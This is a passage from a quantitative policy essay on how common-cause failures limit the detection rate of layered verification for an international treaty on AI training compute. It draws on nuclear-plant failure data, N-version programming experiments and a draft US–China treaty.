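| Two alarms required | Three layers | Four layers | Five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 97.20% | 99.63% | 99.95% |
| β = 5% | 96.95% | 99.18% | 99.46% |

The ceiling is still 99.5 percent, but it takes more layers to get close to it. The fourth layer now adds 2.2 percentage points and the fifth about 0.3, compared with less than 0.1 and less than 0.01 when one alarm was enough. The fourth and fifth layers are therefore more useful to a verifier who needs corroboration than the earlier tables show.

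Requiring two layers to work might also lower the ceiling. If a common cause can disable some layers and spare others, a violation can now get through even when one of five layers still works. In the guideline's scheme, requiring two working components out of five instead of one raises the correction factor from 0.2 to 0.8, which makes the shared part four times as large.

### Layers that are not alike

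Real layers would differ in quality. Suppose chip attestation misses 5 percent of violations, inspections miss 10 percent and power monitoring misses 20 percent. If the misses were independent, all three layers would miss 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20, or 0.1 percent, of violations. To account for shared misses, we have to choose what β should multiply.

The model does not cover unlike layers, because engineers built it for components of the same kind. Rausand lists the symmetry assumptions in many common-cause models: every channel has the same failure rate, every combination of a given number of failures is equally likely, and removing one channel does not affect the rest. O'Connor and Mosleh say the restriction to identical components is a limiting factor in many applications. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association says only that unlike components are more complicated to model and refers readers to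 a specialist handbook. An analyst modelling treaty layers therefore has to choose a convention and state it.

One option is to apply β to the smallest miss rate. With a β of 5 percent, *c* is 5 percent of attestation's 5 percent miss rate, or 0.25 percent. Removing those shared misses from each layer leaves *r* at about 4.8, 9.8 and 19.8 percent. The product of these three rates adds another 0.09 percent, so the joint miss rate is about 0.34 percent.

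Another convention is to apply β to the geometric mean of the miss rates, the cube root of their product, which here is exactly 10 percent. Then *c* is 0.5 percent and the joint miss rate is about 0.58 percent. The two conventions give results that differ by a factor of 1.7 on the same inputs, and the inputs provide no basis for choosing between them.

Adding weaker layers does show up a difference, though. Suppose that the verifier adds a whistleblower programme that misses 40 percent of violations, and then national intelligence, which misses 30 percent:

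| Joint miss rate, β = 5% | Three layers | Four layers | Five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product rule | 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.012% |
| β applied to the smallest miss rate | 0.34% | 0.29% | 0.26% |
| β applied to the geometric mean | 0.58% | 0.74% | 0.83% |

With the geometric mean, the calculated joint miss rate *rises* as the verifier adds layers. This cannot be right, because when any one alarm counts, an extra layer may be useless but cannot make the others miss a violation they would have caught. The rate rises because weak layers raise the mean, which sets *c*. An analyst could correct this by lowering β for each larger group, but that would require another guess.

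The smallest miss rate is the safer choice for comparing different numbers of layers. It also keeps *c* from exceeding the best layer's miss rate, as required, whatever the value of β. With the geometric mean, *c* exceeds that limit in the three-layer case once β goes above 50 percent. However, using the smallest miss rate gives a lower floor, which makes verification look more effective. Someone who wants a cautious figure for one fixed set of layers might reasonably prefer the geometric mean, or could skip β and estimate *c* directly.

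### What the miss rates alone can prove

Both conventions assume a particular kind of dependence. A verifier who assumes nothing about dependence, and knows only that the three original layers miss 5, 10 and 20 percent, can conclude that the joint miss rate is between 0 and 5 percent.

To see why, suppose there are 1,000 secret runs. Attestation misses 50 of them, the inspectors miss 100 and the power analysts miss 200. A run escapes only if all three layers miss it. At worst, the other two layers also miss all 50 runs that attestation misses, and 5 percent of runs escape. The share can't be higher because attestation catches the other 950. At best, the three layers never all miss the same run, so together they detect all 1,000. This is possible because they have only 350 misses in total, few enough for each to fall on a different run.

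The upper bound is always the smallest miss rate. The lower bound is zero whenever the detection rates add up to at least 100 percent, as they do here with 95, 90 and 80. Three layers that each detected 30 percent of violations could together detect at most 90 percent, so at least 10 percent would escape.

The whole range is possible in principle, and all the estimates so far are near the bottom of it. When β is applied to the smallest miss rate, a β of zero gives the product, 0.1 percent, and a β of 100 percent gives the upper bound, 5 percent. Figures below 0.1 percent require negative dependence, where a miss by one layer makes a miss by another *less* likely. Rausand illustrates this with two machines that heat or shake each other: when one is down for repair, the other runs in better conditions. He adds that positive dependence is usually more relevant in risk analysis, though negative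 dependence can matter too.

In a treaty, negative dependence would arise if an attack on the chips needed accomplices who might talk, as Baker and colleagues argue.

Evidence about pairs of layers would narrow the range. If the verifier knew that attestation and inspections both miss the same run only 1 percent of the time, the joint miss rate of all three layers could not exceed 1 percent. Adding layers narrows the range much less. In the five-layer example, adding the whistleblower and intelligence layers leaves the upper bound at 5 percent, because attestation is still the best layer. A fifth layer lowers the upper bound only if it is better than the best of the other four.

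### A wrong miss rate is a different mistake

Dependence between layers can make a combined figure wrong. So can an error in one layer's miss rate, even when the layers are independent.

Power monitoring is a good example because researchers have started to measure what it can do. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked how much hidden computation a machine could do without contradicting its power meter reading. (Baker is also lead author on the six-layer proposal.) They derived an upper bound from chip physics and calculated its value using measurements on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip.

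In the worst case, where the verifier has only the power reading and a check on the declared type of arithmetic, the upper bound on hidden computation is 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The meter could therefore fail to rule out a hidden computation as large as that entire capacity. The bound can exceed 1 because it is measured in the declared type of arithmetic, and chips carry out some types faster than others. It is deliberately conservative because it combines several worst cases that may never occur together. The researchers demonstrated hidden work equal to 0.41 of capacity, so the true worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

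The bound drops to 0.059 of capacity in the most restricted case, where the verifier re-runs the declared work on trusted hardware and observes the original chips' operating conditions. This case also limits the hidden work to two kinds of workload that the researchers measured. No method of observing those operating conditions is ready for use, and without one, re-running the work barely lowers the bound from about 1.

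Kimpson and colleagues use β for their bound, which is a share of a machine's capacity, whereas the beta factor is a share of a layer's misses. The two are unrelated, so a figure of 0.059 from their paper is not evidence that 5.9 percent of misses have a common cause.

The researchers' bound gives the size of the computation that a meter cannot rule out, whereas a miss rate is the probability of failing to detect a particular violation. The two are indirectly connected, because the verifier cannot count on the meter to reveal a secret run that fits inside the bound. The measurements cover only individual chips of a single model, with energy readings from the chip's own counter, and the researchers offer no version for a whole data centre. The measurements also concern meters inside known sites, so they do not affect the search for undeclared sites on the electricity grid. The sensor layer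 that Baker and colleagues propose combines power readings with checks that the declared work is accurate, which puts it somewhere between the two extremes if the open technical problems can be solved.

Still, the worst case is a reason to ask what happens if power monitoring detects nothing. In the three-layer example, its miss rate rises from 20 to 100 percent, so the combined miss rate becomes 0.05 × 0.10 × 1, or 0.5 percent. That is five times the original 0.1 percent, even with all layers independent. If the two remaining layers also share a common cause, with β at 5 percent of the smaller miss rate, the combined miss rate rises to about 0.71 percent.

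| Three unlike layers | Independent | β = 5% of the smallest miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Power monitoring misses 20% | 0.1% | 0.34% |
| Power monitoring misses everything | 0.5% | 0.71% |

In this case the wrong input does more harm than the common cause, and correcting one mistake leaves the other in place. With five good, equal layers, the estimate of β matters far more than any single layer's miss rate. If each layer misses 10 percent and β is 5 percent, there are 501 escapes per 100,000 runs. If one layer turns out to detect nothing, the number rises to 508. If all five work as claimed but β is really 10 percent, it rises to 1,001. Checking how good each layer is therefore helps most when a verifier has only a few.

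## Is a common-cause fraction of a few percent realistic?

The β values of 1 to 10 percent in the tables above come from a rule of thumb that engineers commonly use for well-designed redundant equipment, such as paired sensors or pumps, when they have no data of their own. The range is based as much on judgement as on measurement. For a pair of sensors, the checklist in Part 6 of IEC 61508 awards points for precautions such as separate cabling and staff training, then converts the total into a β of 1, 2, 5 or 10 percent, so even a very bad installation gets a β of no more than 10 percent.

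A scoring method that the engineer R. A. Humphreys published in 1987 allows higher values. It grades a system on eight factors, including how far apart the units are, how similar they are and how well the staff are trained. The worst grade on all eight gives a β of 30 percent. For layers that each miss 10 percent of violations, that would cap detection at 97 percent.

Both methods are for industrial equipment, and the best public records of how such equipment fails together come from nuclear plants.

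### What nuclear plants have recorded

Idaho National Laboratory keeps a database of common-cause failures at US nuclear plants for the NRC. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2021) reports that in a group of two redundant components, about 2 percent of failure events disable both. That average covers 1997 to 2015, and the equivalent for 1991 to 2005 was 4 percent. In groups of three, about 0.5 percent of events disable all three, and in groups of four, 0.25 percent disable all four.

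These figures are shares of events, and the laboratory treats them as equal to β for a pair of components in its tables. Weighting the events, as in the earlier four-component example, would roughly double the 2 percent to 4 percent. The right conversion depends on whether a plant tests the two components together or in turn, but either way, a few percent is a realistic average for pairs of components in a nuclear plant.

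The average covers very different kinds of equipment:

| Pairs of components at US nuclear plants | Failure events that take out both |
|---|---|
| Travelling screens, clogged by extreme conditions | 15.3% |
| Service water strainers, clogged | 7.0% |
| Auxiliary feedwater pumps, failing to start | 3.65% |
| All motor-driven pumps, failing to start | 1.07% |

Travelling screens are moving filters that keep debris out of a plant's water intake. Two screens in the same water face the same debris, so they often clog together. The figure for all motor-driven pumps comes from *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which also splits it by cause. Among failures with an environmental cause, such as flooding, heat or debris, the share that disables both pumps rises to 3.47 percent.

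The figures for larger groups are mildly encouraging, because the share of events that disable the whole group falls faster than the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's correction factors imply. But even four identical components have a measurable chance of failing together. The database also covers only shared failures within the same system at the same plant, and it excludes those caused by the failure of equipment outside the components. If two pumps stop because their shared power supply has failed, analysts model that separately as a knock-on failure.

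The nuclear figures describe accidental failures of similar hardware and exclude the obvious shared dependencies, which analysts handle separately. A verifier who borrows a β of 3 percent from them therefore still has to account separately for the failure of anything that several treaty layers visibly rely on.

The data are also becoming scarcer. The database gained about 33 common-cause events a year between 1997 and 2001 but only about 3 a year between 2017 and 2020. Fewer events are good for the plants, but Ma and colleagues warn that estimates will become increasingly difficult.

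### Separately written programs that fail together

Treaty layers would come from different teams using different technologies, so identical pumps may be a poor guide. Software engineers have studied a closer case called *N-version programming*, in which several teams separately write the same program, and the computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method depends on the versions containing different errors.

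Knight and Leveson published the classic test in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases to enter the experiment. Twenty-seven did, nine from Virginia and eighteen from Irvine, and Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million random cases.

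Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if the failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of those cases.

The overlap was extremely uneven. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Irvine program failed on all of those cases. Another Virginia program failed 53 times and shared only two of those failures with any Irvine program, so a single β for the whole collection would not describe either Virginia program.

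Knight and Leveson traced some of the shared failures to subtle mistakes in geometry. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also counts. The students made the same mistake without copying from each other because they found the same part of the problem hard.

Some advocates of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their original paper covered one small application, and they had concluded only that reliability may be lower than independence predicts, not that the method never works.

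AI systems now make such experiments easy to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave AI coding agents the same specification and kept 48 of the resulting programs. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many programs computed the circle through three points, but the specification called for the smallest circle containing them, which is not always the same.

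Voting still helped a great deal. Across all possible trios, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote. But the worst trios failed 419 times, because two or more of their members made the same mistakes, which voting cannot correct.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve AI models write programs for 224 contest-style problems in five programming languages. They then compared the reliability gain from majority voting with the gain predicted if the programs failed independently. Voting among three programs achieved 43 percent of the predicted gain, and voting among five achieved 44 percent. When the same model wrote all the programs in a vote, the figures were 27 and 24 percent.

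The models were not the strongest available, and the researchers excluded problems that nearly every program solved or nearly every program failed. Their baseline also treats all test cases as equally difficult, so part of the measured dependence reflects hard cases rather than a shared flaw. That part still matters to a verifier, because hard cases also make layers miss together.

They also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most of the failures had the same root cause. Two treaty layers might likewise miss different violations in a trial and still share a weakness.

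### Hard cases are enough

Programs can fail together without any event that disables them all. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out the explanation that Eckhardt and Lee gave for software in the 1980s, which is that some inputs are difficult for everyone. Applied to two treaty layers, it gives

joint miss rate = *q*₁ × *q*₂ + covariance

The covariance measures how far the two layers find the same violations difficult. Suppose that half of all secret runs are easy to detect, so each layer misses 2 percent of them, and half are hard, so each layer misses 18 percent. Each layer then misses 10 percent overall. Even if the layers are independent within each half, two of them jointly miss 1.64 percent of runs instead of 1 percent. Five jointly miss about 9 in 100,000 instead of 1. (These figures are illustrative.)

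Separate teams, budgets and technologies do not make layers independent if the same runs are hard for all of them to detect. Of the lessons from software, this one applies most directly to treaties.

The percentages measured in these experiments do not transfer to treaty layers. The programs all had the same task and specification, while a power meter and a whistleblower have almost nothing in common. The experiments also used majority votes, whereas one true alarm can be enough to detect a violation. Under that rule, the 1986 programs would have had a perfect record as a group, since six of them never failed. The experiments are therefore good reason to doubt the product rule for treaty layers, but they do not provide a value of β for those layers.

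### What treaty layers could share

Treaty layers have at least three plausible common causes.

A *common chip supplier* could affect most of the technical layers. If one company designs the AI chips and also makes parts for the network taps and power sensors, a flaw in its products could let the prover falsify several sets of readings.

A *common analysis system* could affect more layers. A verifier would receive enormous quantities of certificates, power records, inspection notes and satellite images, and might well use one AI system to sort them. If that system wrongly treats a pattern as harmless, it may dismiss good evidence from every layer that feeds into it, including a whistleblower's report. Hiring separate organisations would not necessarily help. Ghanem points out that two organisations with separate staff, management and finances can still share blind spots because they license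 the same model. Even models from different vendors may have learned from much of the same data.

In *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe nuclear industry guidance to assume that a shared software fault disables the whole safety system, then work out the consequences. They object that this approach can understate how safe digital systems are. For a treaty with no failure data, though, it is useful to ask which layers would still work if the analysis system missed everything.

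A *common list of declared sites* is the most serious of the three, because the layers can all work perfectly and still miss the run.

### A run at a site that nobody declared

Several layers work only at data centres the verifier knows about. Suppose a state secretly builds another one and fills it with chips unknown to the verifier. (Moving registered chips there would leave a gap in their records.) The verifier receives no certificates from these chips because they are not in the inventory. The building has no meters and gets no inspections. The staff the verifier interviews at declared sites may know nothing about it.

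This is the extreme form of a hard case, since improving these site layers makes no difference.

Suppose that 30 of 1,000 secret runs, or 3 percent, take place at undeclared sites and the other 970 at declared sites. Three site layers that each independently miss 10 percent of the runs at declared sites would together miss only about 1 of the 970. Unless some other layer finds them, the 30 runs at undeclared sites also escape, which brings the total to about 31. Those 30 would escape even if the site layers were perfect.

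So *c* is 3 percent whatever the site layers achieve, and detection cannot exceed 97 percent. As in the earlier example with the same *c*, β is much larger than 3 percent, and better site layers push it higher still:

| Each site layer misses, at declared sites | Miss rate over all runs (*q*) | Beta factor (β) | Three layers detect | Product rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.7% | 24% | 96.90% | 99.80% |
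| 5% | 7.9% | 38% | 96.99% | 99.95% |
| 1% | 4.0% | 76% | 97.00% | 99.99% |

In the last row, each layer misses very few runs at declared sites, and about three-quarters of its misses are runs that no site layer could have detected. A β in the usual range of 1 to 10 percent would be far too low here. An analyst would do better to estimate the share of runs at undeclared sites directly and use β only for the other shared causes. With a β of 3 percent and a miss rate of 10 percent at declared sites, those other causes would add only about 0.3 percentage points to the floor.

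*c* includes only runs that no other layer would detect, and satellite images, grid records, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies do not depend on the list of declared sites. If together they would detect half of the undeclared runs, *c* would fall to 1.5 percent. More generally, *c* is the share of runs at undeclared sites multiplied by the chance that these other layers all miss such a run.

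Nobody knows what that share would be, but 3 percent may be too low, because close monitoring of declared sites gives a cheating state a reason to build elsewhere.

Iraq's nuclear programme is a well-known precedent. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and before 1991 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked its declared nuclear material without finding any significant diversion. But Iraq was secretly developing ways to enrich uranium for weapons, partly at an undeclared plant in Tarmiya and partly in buildings at the Tuwaitha research complex that the inspectors did not visit. Foreign intelligence agencies suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb but underestimated the scale of the effort. It came to light after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access. More accurate checks on the declared material would not have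 revealed the plant at Tarmiya. One case is not enough to estimate *c*, but it shows that site inspections and foreign intelligence can both miss most of the same large programme.

### Unlike layers, but a determined opponent

Treaty layers probably share fewer causes of failure than identical pumps do. Chip attestation depends on silicon and cryptography, power monitoring on physical sensors, and whistleblower programmes on people, so a cryptographic flaw does not stop an engineer from reporting a violation. In the nuclear database, using different kinds of equipment or procedures is among the leading defences against common-cause failures.

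The software experiments support the same conclusion. With a mix of AI models, a vote of five captured 44 percent of the predicted gain, up from 24 percent without mixing, and the best pairing of models reached 69 percent. Those programs all did the same job in much the same way, so layers that use different methods might do better. Ghanem also argues that fixed-rule checking tools and mathematical proofs can restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover. He cites Littlewood and Miller, who showed that, in theory, deliberately different methods can fail together *less* often than independent ones.

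However, a state planning a secret run has every reason to look for a weakness that several layers share. It could study the verifier's suppliers, bribe an analyst or build a site that is not on the list. A cause that would rarely arise by accident could then account for many of the actual violations. None of the figures from nuclear plants or software trials includes this kind of search, because the nuclear failures were accidental and the million test cases in each of the two interceptor experiments were random.

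Plant operators have also had decades of failures to learn from. When two pumps stop together, they can find the cause and fix it, which may be part of why the number of events has fallen so much. A verifier, however, may never learn that all its layers missed a run.

Both arguments seem right, but they apply to different parts of *c*. Dissimilar layers could well have an accidental β of a few percent or less. But that figure would be a poor guide to the risk from deliberate attempts to exploit shared weaknesses or from undeclared sites, either of which could matter far more than accidents. A β of 3 percent is therefore reasonable for accidental causes but optimistic for all causes combined.

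### Averaging over an uncertain β

If β could plausibly be 1 percent or 20 percent, the choice of a middle value matters. For a given miss rate, the floor is proportional to β, so the expected floor depends on the *mean* of the possible values of β.

Suppose a verifier thinks β is equally likely to be 1 percent or 19 percent, and each layer misses 10 percent of violations. The floor is then equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 1.9 percent, and its mean is 1 percent.

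When a number might vary by a factor of ten or more, people often use the geometric midpoint, the square root of the product of the two ends. Here that is √(1 × 19), or about 4.4 percent, which gives a floor of 0.44 percent. This understates the expected floor by a factor of more than two. The high value contributes 95 percent of the mean, so evidence against it would be much more useful than a refinement of the low one.

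The same gap between mean and median appears in the nuclear estimates. For pairs of 480-volt circuit breakers that fail to open, Ma and Kvarfordt list about 14 independent failures between 2006 and 2020 and no common-cause failures. Their estimate is still above zero because they combine this record with experience from other equipment. The median is 0.55 percent and the mean is 1.27 percent, again more than twice as high, even though the breaker is a simple component that many plants have used for years. There is a 5 percent chance that the true value is above 4.95 percent.

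A treaty verifier would be uncertain about *q* as well. If β and *q* tend to be high together, multiplying their means gives a floor that is too low. For example, a state that is unusually good at secrecy might raise both the miss rate of each layer and the share of misses that the layers have in common. Suppose the verifier is equally likely to face an ordinary state, with *q* at 5 percent and β at 1 percent, or a skilful one, with *q* at 15 percent and β at 19 percent. Both means are still 10 percent, and multiplying them gives a floor of 1 percent. But the actual floors for the two states are 0.05 percent and 2.85 percent, which average 1.45 percent.

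## Can better, additional or repeated checks lower the floor?

A verifier who finds the floor too high can improve its layers, add new ones or check more often. These steps lower the floor only if they expose some of the violations that the common cause hides. The examples below use illustrative rates. Each layer initially misses 10 percent of secret runs and β is 5 percent, so a common cause blinds every layer in 0.5 percent of violations.

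### Upgrades that leave the common cause alone

Four such layers together miss 0.508 percent of violations. Suppose engineers halve each layer's miss rate, from 10 to 5 percent, but remove only misses that occur independently in each layer. They install better power meters, tighten the checks on chip certificates and train the inspectors. None of these changes stops a mole at headquarters from passing on the verifier's plans.

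As in the earlier five-layer example, *c* stays at 0.5 percent and β doubles to 10 percent. The miss rate without a common cause, *r*, falls from about 9.5 to 4.5 percent, and the joint miss rate becomes

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0452⁴ = 0.005004

or 0.500 percent. Out of 100,000 secret runs, 508 escaped before the upgrades and 500 escape afterwards. Even if the engineers eliminated every separate miss, 500 would still escape. Each layer would then detect 99.5 percent of violations by itself, and so would all four together.

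Halving the shared misses does far more. With β at 2.5 percent and *q* still at 10 percent, *c* falls to 0.25 percent and the joint miss rate to about 0.26 percent. (Holding *q* fixed assumes that separate misses rise slightly, which is the flaw Rausand pointed out. Here the correction is too small to matter.)

| Four layers | Miss rate (*q*) | β | Floor (*c*) | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
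| Before any upgrade | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.508% |
| Fewer separate misses | 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.500% |
| Half the shared misses | 10% | 2.5% | 0.25% | 0.259% |
| Half of both | 5% | 5% | 0.25% | 0.251% |

Ordinary upgrades help more when a verifier has only a few layers. With two layers, halving *q* by removing separate misses cuts the joint miss rate from 1.41 to 0.70 percent, because most joint misses happen when both layers fail separately by coincidence.

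Baker and colleagues' list of open research problems includes projects that would improve a single layer and projects that could expose flaws shared by several. Predicting how much power a declared AI workload should draw would improve the sensor layer but do little for the others. Another project is to scan a finished chip and check that its physical layout matches the published design. If the verifier applied that check to every device it relies on, it could catch a supplier who had put the same hidden flaw into several layers. The list also includes red teaming, in which experts play the cheating state and try to defeat the system. A red team that attacks one layer at a time will mostly find separate weaknesses, so a verifier trying to lower the floor should ask it to get past several layers with a single trick.

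### A weak layer outside the group

Suppose a verifier with three of the original layers can add one more and has two candidates. One detects 90 percent of violations but is subject to the same common cause as the existing three. The other detects half of violations, but the common cause does not affect it.

A fourth layer that catches 50 percent of secret runs and is unaffected by the common cause reduces misses more than a 90-percent layer that is affected by it. Of 100,000 secret runs, 587 escape the first three layers, 500 because of the common cause and 87 by coincidence. The 90-percent layer catches none of the 500 and 79 of the 87, which leaves 508. The 50-percent layer catches half of each group, which leaves about 293.

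In the formula, the insider adds another factor of *r* to the separate term and leaves *c* untouched. The outsider's miss rate, *s*, multiplies everything:

joint miss rate = *s* × [*c* + (1 − *c*)*r*³]

The floor therefore falls from *c* to *s* × *c*, or from 0.5 to 0.25 percent.

An outsider can be much worse than this and still be worth having. It would match the insider if it detected only 13.4 percent of violations. The best outsider may be a layer the verifier already has. If the mole works at headquarters, the verifier could move one of its four layers to a separate office that never shares its plans. This would make the layers harder to coordinate, but if the moved layer detected 90 percent of violations, the joint miss rate would fall from 0.508 to 0.059 percent.

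These results assume that the common cause does not affect the outsider. The outsider's benefit depends mainly on its miss rate for the violations that the common cause hides, which may be higher than its overall miss rate. Suppose a whistleblower programme normally detects half of all violations, but the mole also knows some of the employees who have made contact, which cuts detection of the violations the mole hides to 20 percent. The programme then misses 80 percent of the 500 hidden runs and half of the 87 coincidences, for a joint miss rate of 0.44 percent. This is still better than the result with the insider, but most of the outsider's advantage is lost.

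### Deciding which layers belong together

Nuclear analysts face the same question when they decide which backup generators or pumps to put in one group. The NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* notes that analysts have no guidance on how to weigh similarities such as a shared design or environment. For example, it isn't clear when a different manufacturer is enough to exclude a generator from the group.

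As a practical rule, the NRC proposes putting two redundant components in the same group if analysts use the same failure data for both, and generally in separate groups if they differ enough to need separate data. The agency concedes that this may understate the risk, because generators of different types can still share a maintenance crew and a climate. A treaty verifier has no failure data and so can't apply the rule, but it would also be tempted to treat different checks as independent.

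Diverse equipment can also fail together because of a small shared part. Some plants pair pumps driven by electric motors with pumps driven by steam turbines, so that a loss of electricity won't stop them all. At one plant in 1998, the packing that seals the pump shaft failed in pumps of both kinds. Because there are too few events to estimate the effect of such shared parts, the NRC recommends leaving them out of the standard models and treating them as an uncertainty.

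Treaty layers could have shared parts too. In the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, the network taps and the analog sensors measure different things, but both would probably need a small, physically secured computing cluster to analyse the results. If they used the same cluster, tampering with it could blind both layers without affecting the security features in the AI chips.

A cause that blinds only some layers matters less than one that blinds them all. Suppose the prover corrupts the cluster in 1 percent of the violations that the original common cause does not affect. The chips still catch about nine-tenths of those runs, so the joint miss rate of the three hardware layers rises from 0.587 to only 0.68 percent. If the same attack also blinded the chips, the rate would rise to 1.58 percent. A partial cause also doesn't set a floor, because any added layer it doesn't affect will catch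 some of the runs it hides.

Partial causes are also the most common kind in nuclear plants. The NRC counted 341 common-cause events between 1989 and 2021, and in 74 of them a group of components failed completely. In the other 267, the cause reached only some of the components, or analysts gave part of the event less than full weight.

### Hardware in one group, people in another

Treaty layers divide most naturally into hardware and personnel. If the chips' security features, the network taps and the sensors form one group, with the same rates as before, they jointly miss 0.587 percent of violations.

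Put whistleblowers and staff interviews in the other, and suppose that each misses 30 percent of violations, with a β of 20 percent. The higher β reflects how much the two have in common. According to Baker and colleagues, whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices, and interviews depend on how well the accomplices can lie. A small, loyal and well-rehearsed team could defeat both. For this group *c* is 6 percent, *r* is about 25.5 percent, and the joint miss rate is

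0.06 + 0.94 × 0.2553² = 0.121

or 12.1 percent.

If the two groups are independent, their joint miss rates multiply. The hardware group misses 587 of 100,000 secret runs and the personnel group misses 12.1 percent of those, so 71 escape, or about 0.07 percent. Hardware layers with the same common cause would miss at least 500 of the 100,000 runs, however many layers the verifier installed. Adding two mediocre personnel layers works much better because they don't share the hardware's common cause.

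The floors also multiply, so more layers inside each group could lower the joint miss rate to 0.5 percent of 6 percent, or 0.03 percent.

If a single cause also makes both groups miss 0.1 percent of violations, it adds 100 escapes to the 71 and raises the joint miss rate to about 0.17 percent. That cause then accounts for more than half of all escapes. Adding layers inside the groups could lower the rate only to 0.13 percent, so the verifier would gain more by looking for whatever links the groups.

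| Assumption about the same five layers | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| All independent | 0.009% |
| Two groups, independent of each other | 0.071% |
| Two groups, with a cause spanning both in 0.1% of violations | 0.171% |
| One group, with a common cause in 0.5% of violations | 0.508% |

The individual layers are equally good in every row, except that their miss rates rise very slightly when the spanning cause is added. The estimates differ by a factor of more than 50 because of different assumptions about which layers fail together.

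Nuclear plants provide some evidence about causes that affect more than one group. Many sites have two reactors with similar equipment, and analysts normally treat each reactor's components as a separate group. When the NRC searched its 341 events for failures that hit similar equipment at both reactors at about the same time, it found ten, three of them complete. It concluded that the link between reactors is usually weaker than the link within one system. As a stopgap, it tells analysts to multiply the usual common-cause parameters by 0.1 when a group includes both reactors. For four emergency diesel generators at one such site, this cuts the estimated probability that all four fail together from 46 to 4.6 in a million.

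The search was preliminary and probably missed some cases. The database records events reactor by reactor, so if one pump failed at each reactor for the same reason, neither failure would appear as a common-cause event. Six of the ten cases involved the strainers that keep debris out of cooling water. Separation is weakest there because two reactors on the same river or coast draw in much the same debris. In April 2003, extreme conditions at one site affected two quite different kinds of equipment, diesel generators and strainers, at both reactors on the same day.

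The factor of 0.1 describes similar machines at neighbouring reactors, so it cannot be used as the missing number for a treaty. It does suggest that causes spanning two groups are rarer than causes within one, but that a verifier should still include them. Such causes could include the mole who knows every layer's plans and an AI system that analyses the evidence from both groups.

### Two governments checking the same treaty

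A verifier might also seek redundancy by having two organisations do the checking. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, sets out a draft treaty that takes this approach. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and keep all but the smallest clusters of AI chips at declared, monitored sites. A central technical body would coordinate the monitoring. The United States and China would also each run a separate verification effort, built on their own intelligence services. According to the commentary on the draft, these efforts provide redundancy.

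How much redundancy the American and Chinese efforts provide depends on who is cheating. If a third country carries out a secret run, both governments have reason to look for it. If China does, the Chinese effort won't report it, so detection depends on the American effort, the technical body and the other members. The same applies in reverse if the United States cheats. Suppose each effort misses 20 percent of secret runs. If they are independent, together they miss 4 percent of the runs in third countries. But when one of the two main signatories cheats, which is the case that most worries them, only one of the two efforts would report it, and that effort still misses 20 percent of the runs.

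Even for third countries, the efforts would share some causes of failure. The technical body must pass everything it receives to both governments unfiltered, including declarations, monitoring data, inspection results and chip registers. This is a sensible precaution, because a mistake by the body's own analysts need not mislead anyone else. But if the prover falsifies readings at the source, both governments receive the same false data. If that happens in 5 percent of violations and makes both efforts miss them, while each effort still misses 20 percent overall, the joint miss rate for third countries rises from 4 to 7.4 percent.

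The technical body would also choose the verification methods for declared sites, so a weakness in its cameras or sensors would affect both efforts. The chips also link the two efforts. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and that one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them.

Challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, need the consensus of an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. Either country could block any inspection, including one on its own territory. A veto would look suspicious and might count as a warning in itself, but it would deprive both efforts of the evidence an inspection could provide.

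Sensitive sites are a more troubling case because they could link the hardware and personnel groups. The draft lets the technical body rely more on automated methods at such sites and give foreign inspectors less physical access. According to the commentary, states may also be unable to gather intelligence on work inside a rival's military facilities. A secret run at a military data centre might therefore face weaker inspections, fewer potential whistleblowers and poorer intelligence at once. The draft still requires some way of checking these sites, but the checks would depend mainly on the hardware.

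Other parts of the two efforts would be more independent. Each government would have its own satellites, informants and analysts, and a whistleblower could approach the coalition or any member government. A mole in the US government would not necessarily know what China was monitoring. But the same runs would be hard for both to detect. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 100,000 chips to be easy to find and those with 10,000 to be probably fairly easy. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and think those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. A second intelligence service helps with small sites only if it can find them in a way the first cannot.

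### Checking every month

The analysis so far gives each layer one chance to detect a violation, but a run that lasts a year would give it many. Repeated checks seem to offer the same benefit as additional layers. If a layer has a 10 percent probability of missing a violation each month, and the months are independent, the probability that it misses the violation twelve months in a row is one in a trillion.

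Another round of checks works like another layer and has the same problem, because anything that lasts from one round to the next is a common cause across rounds.

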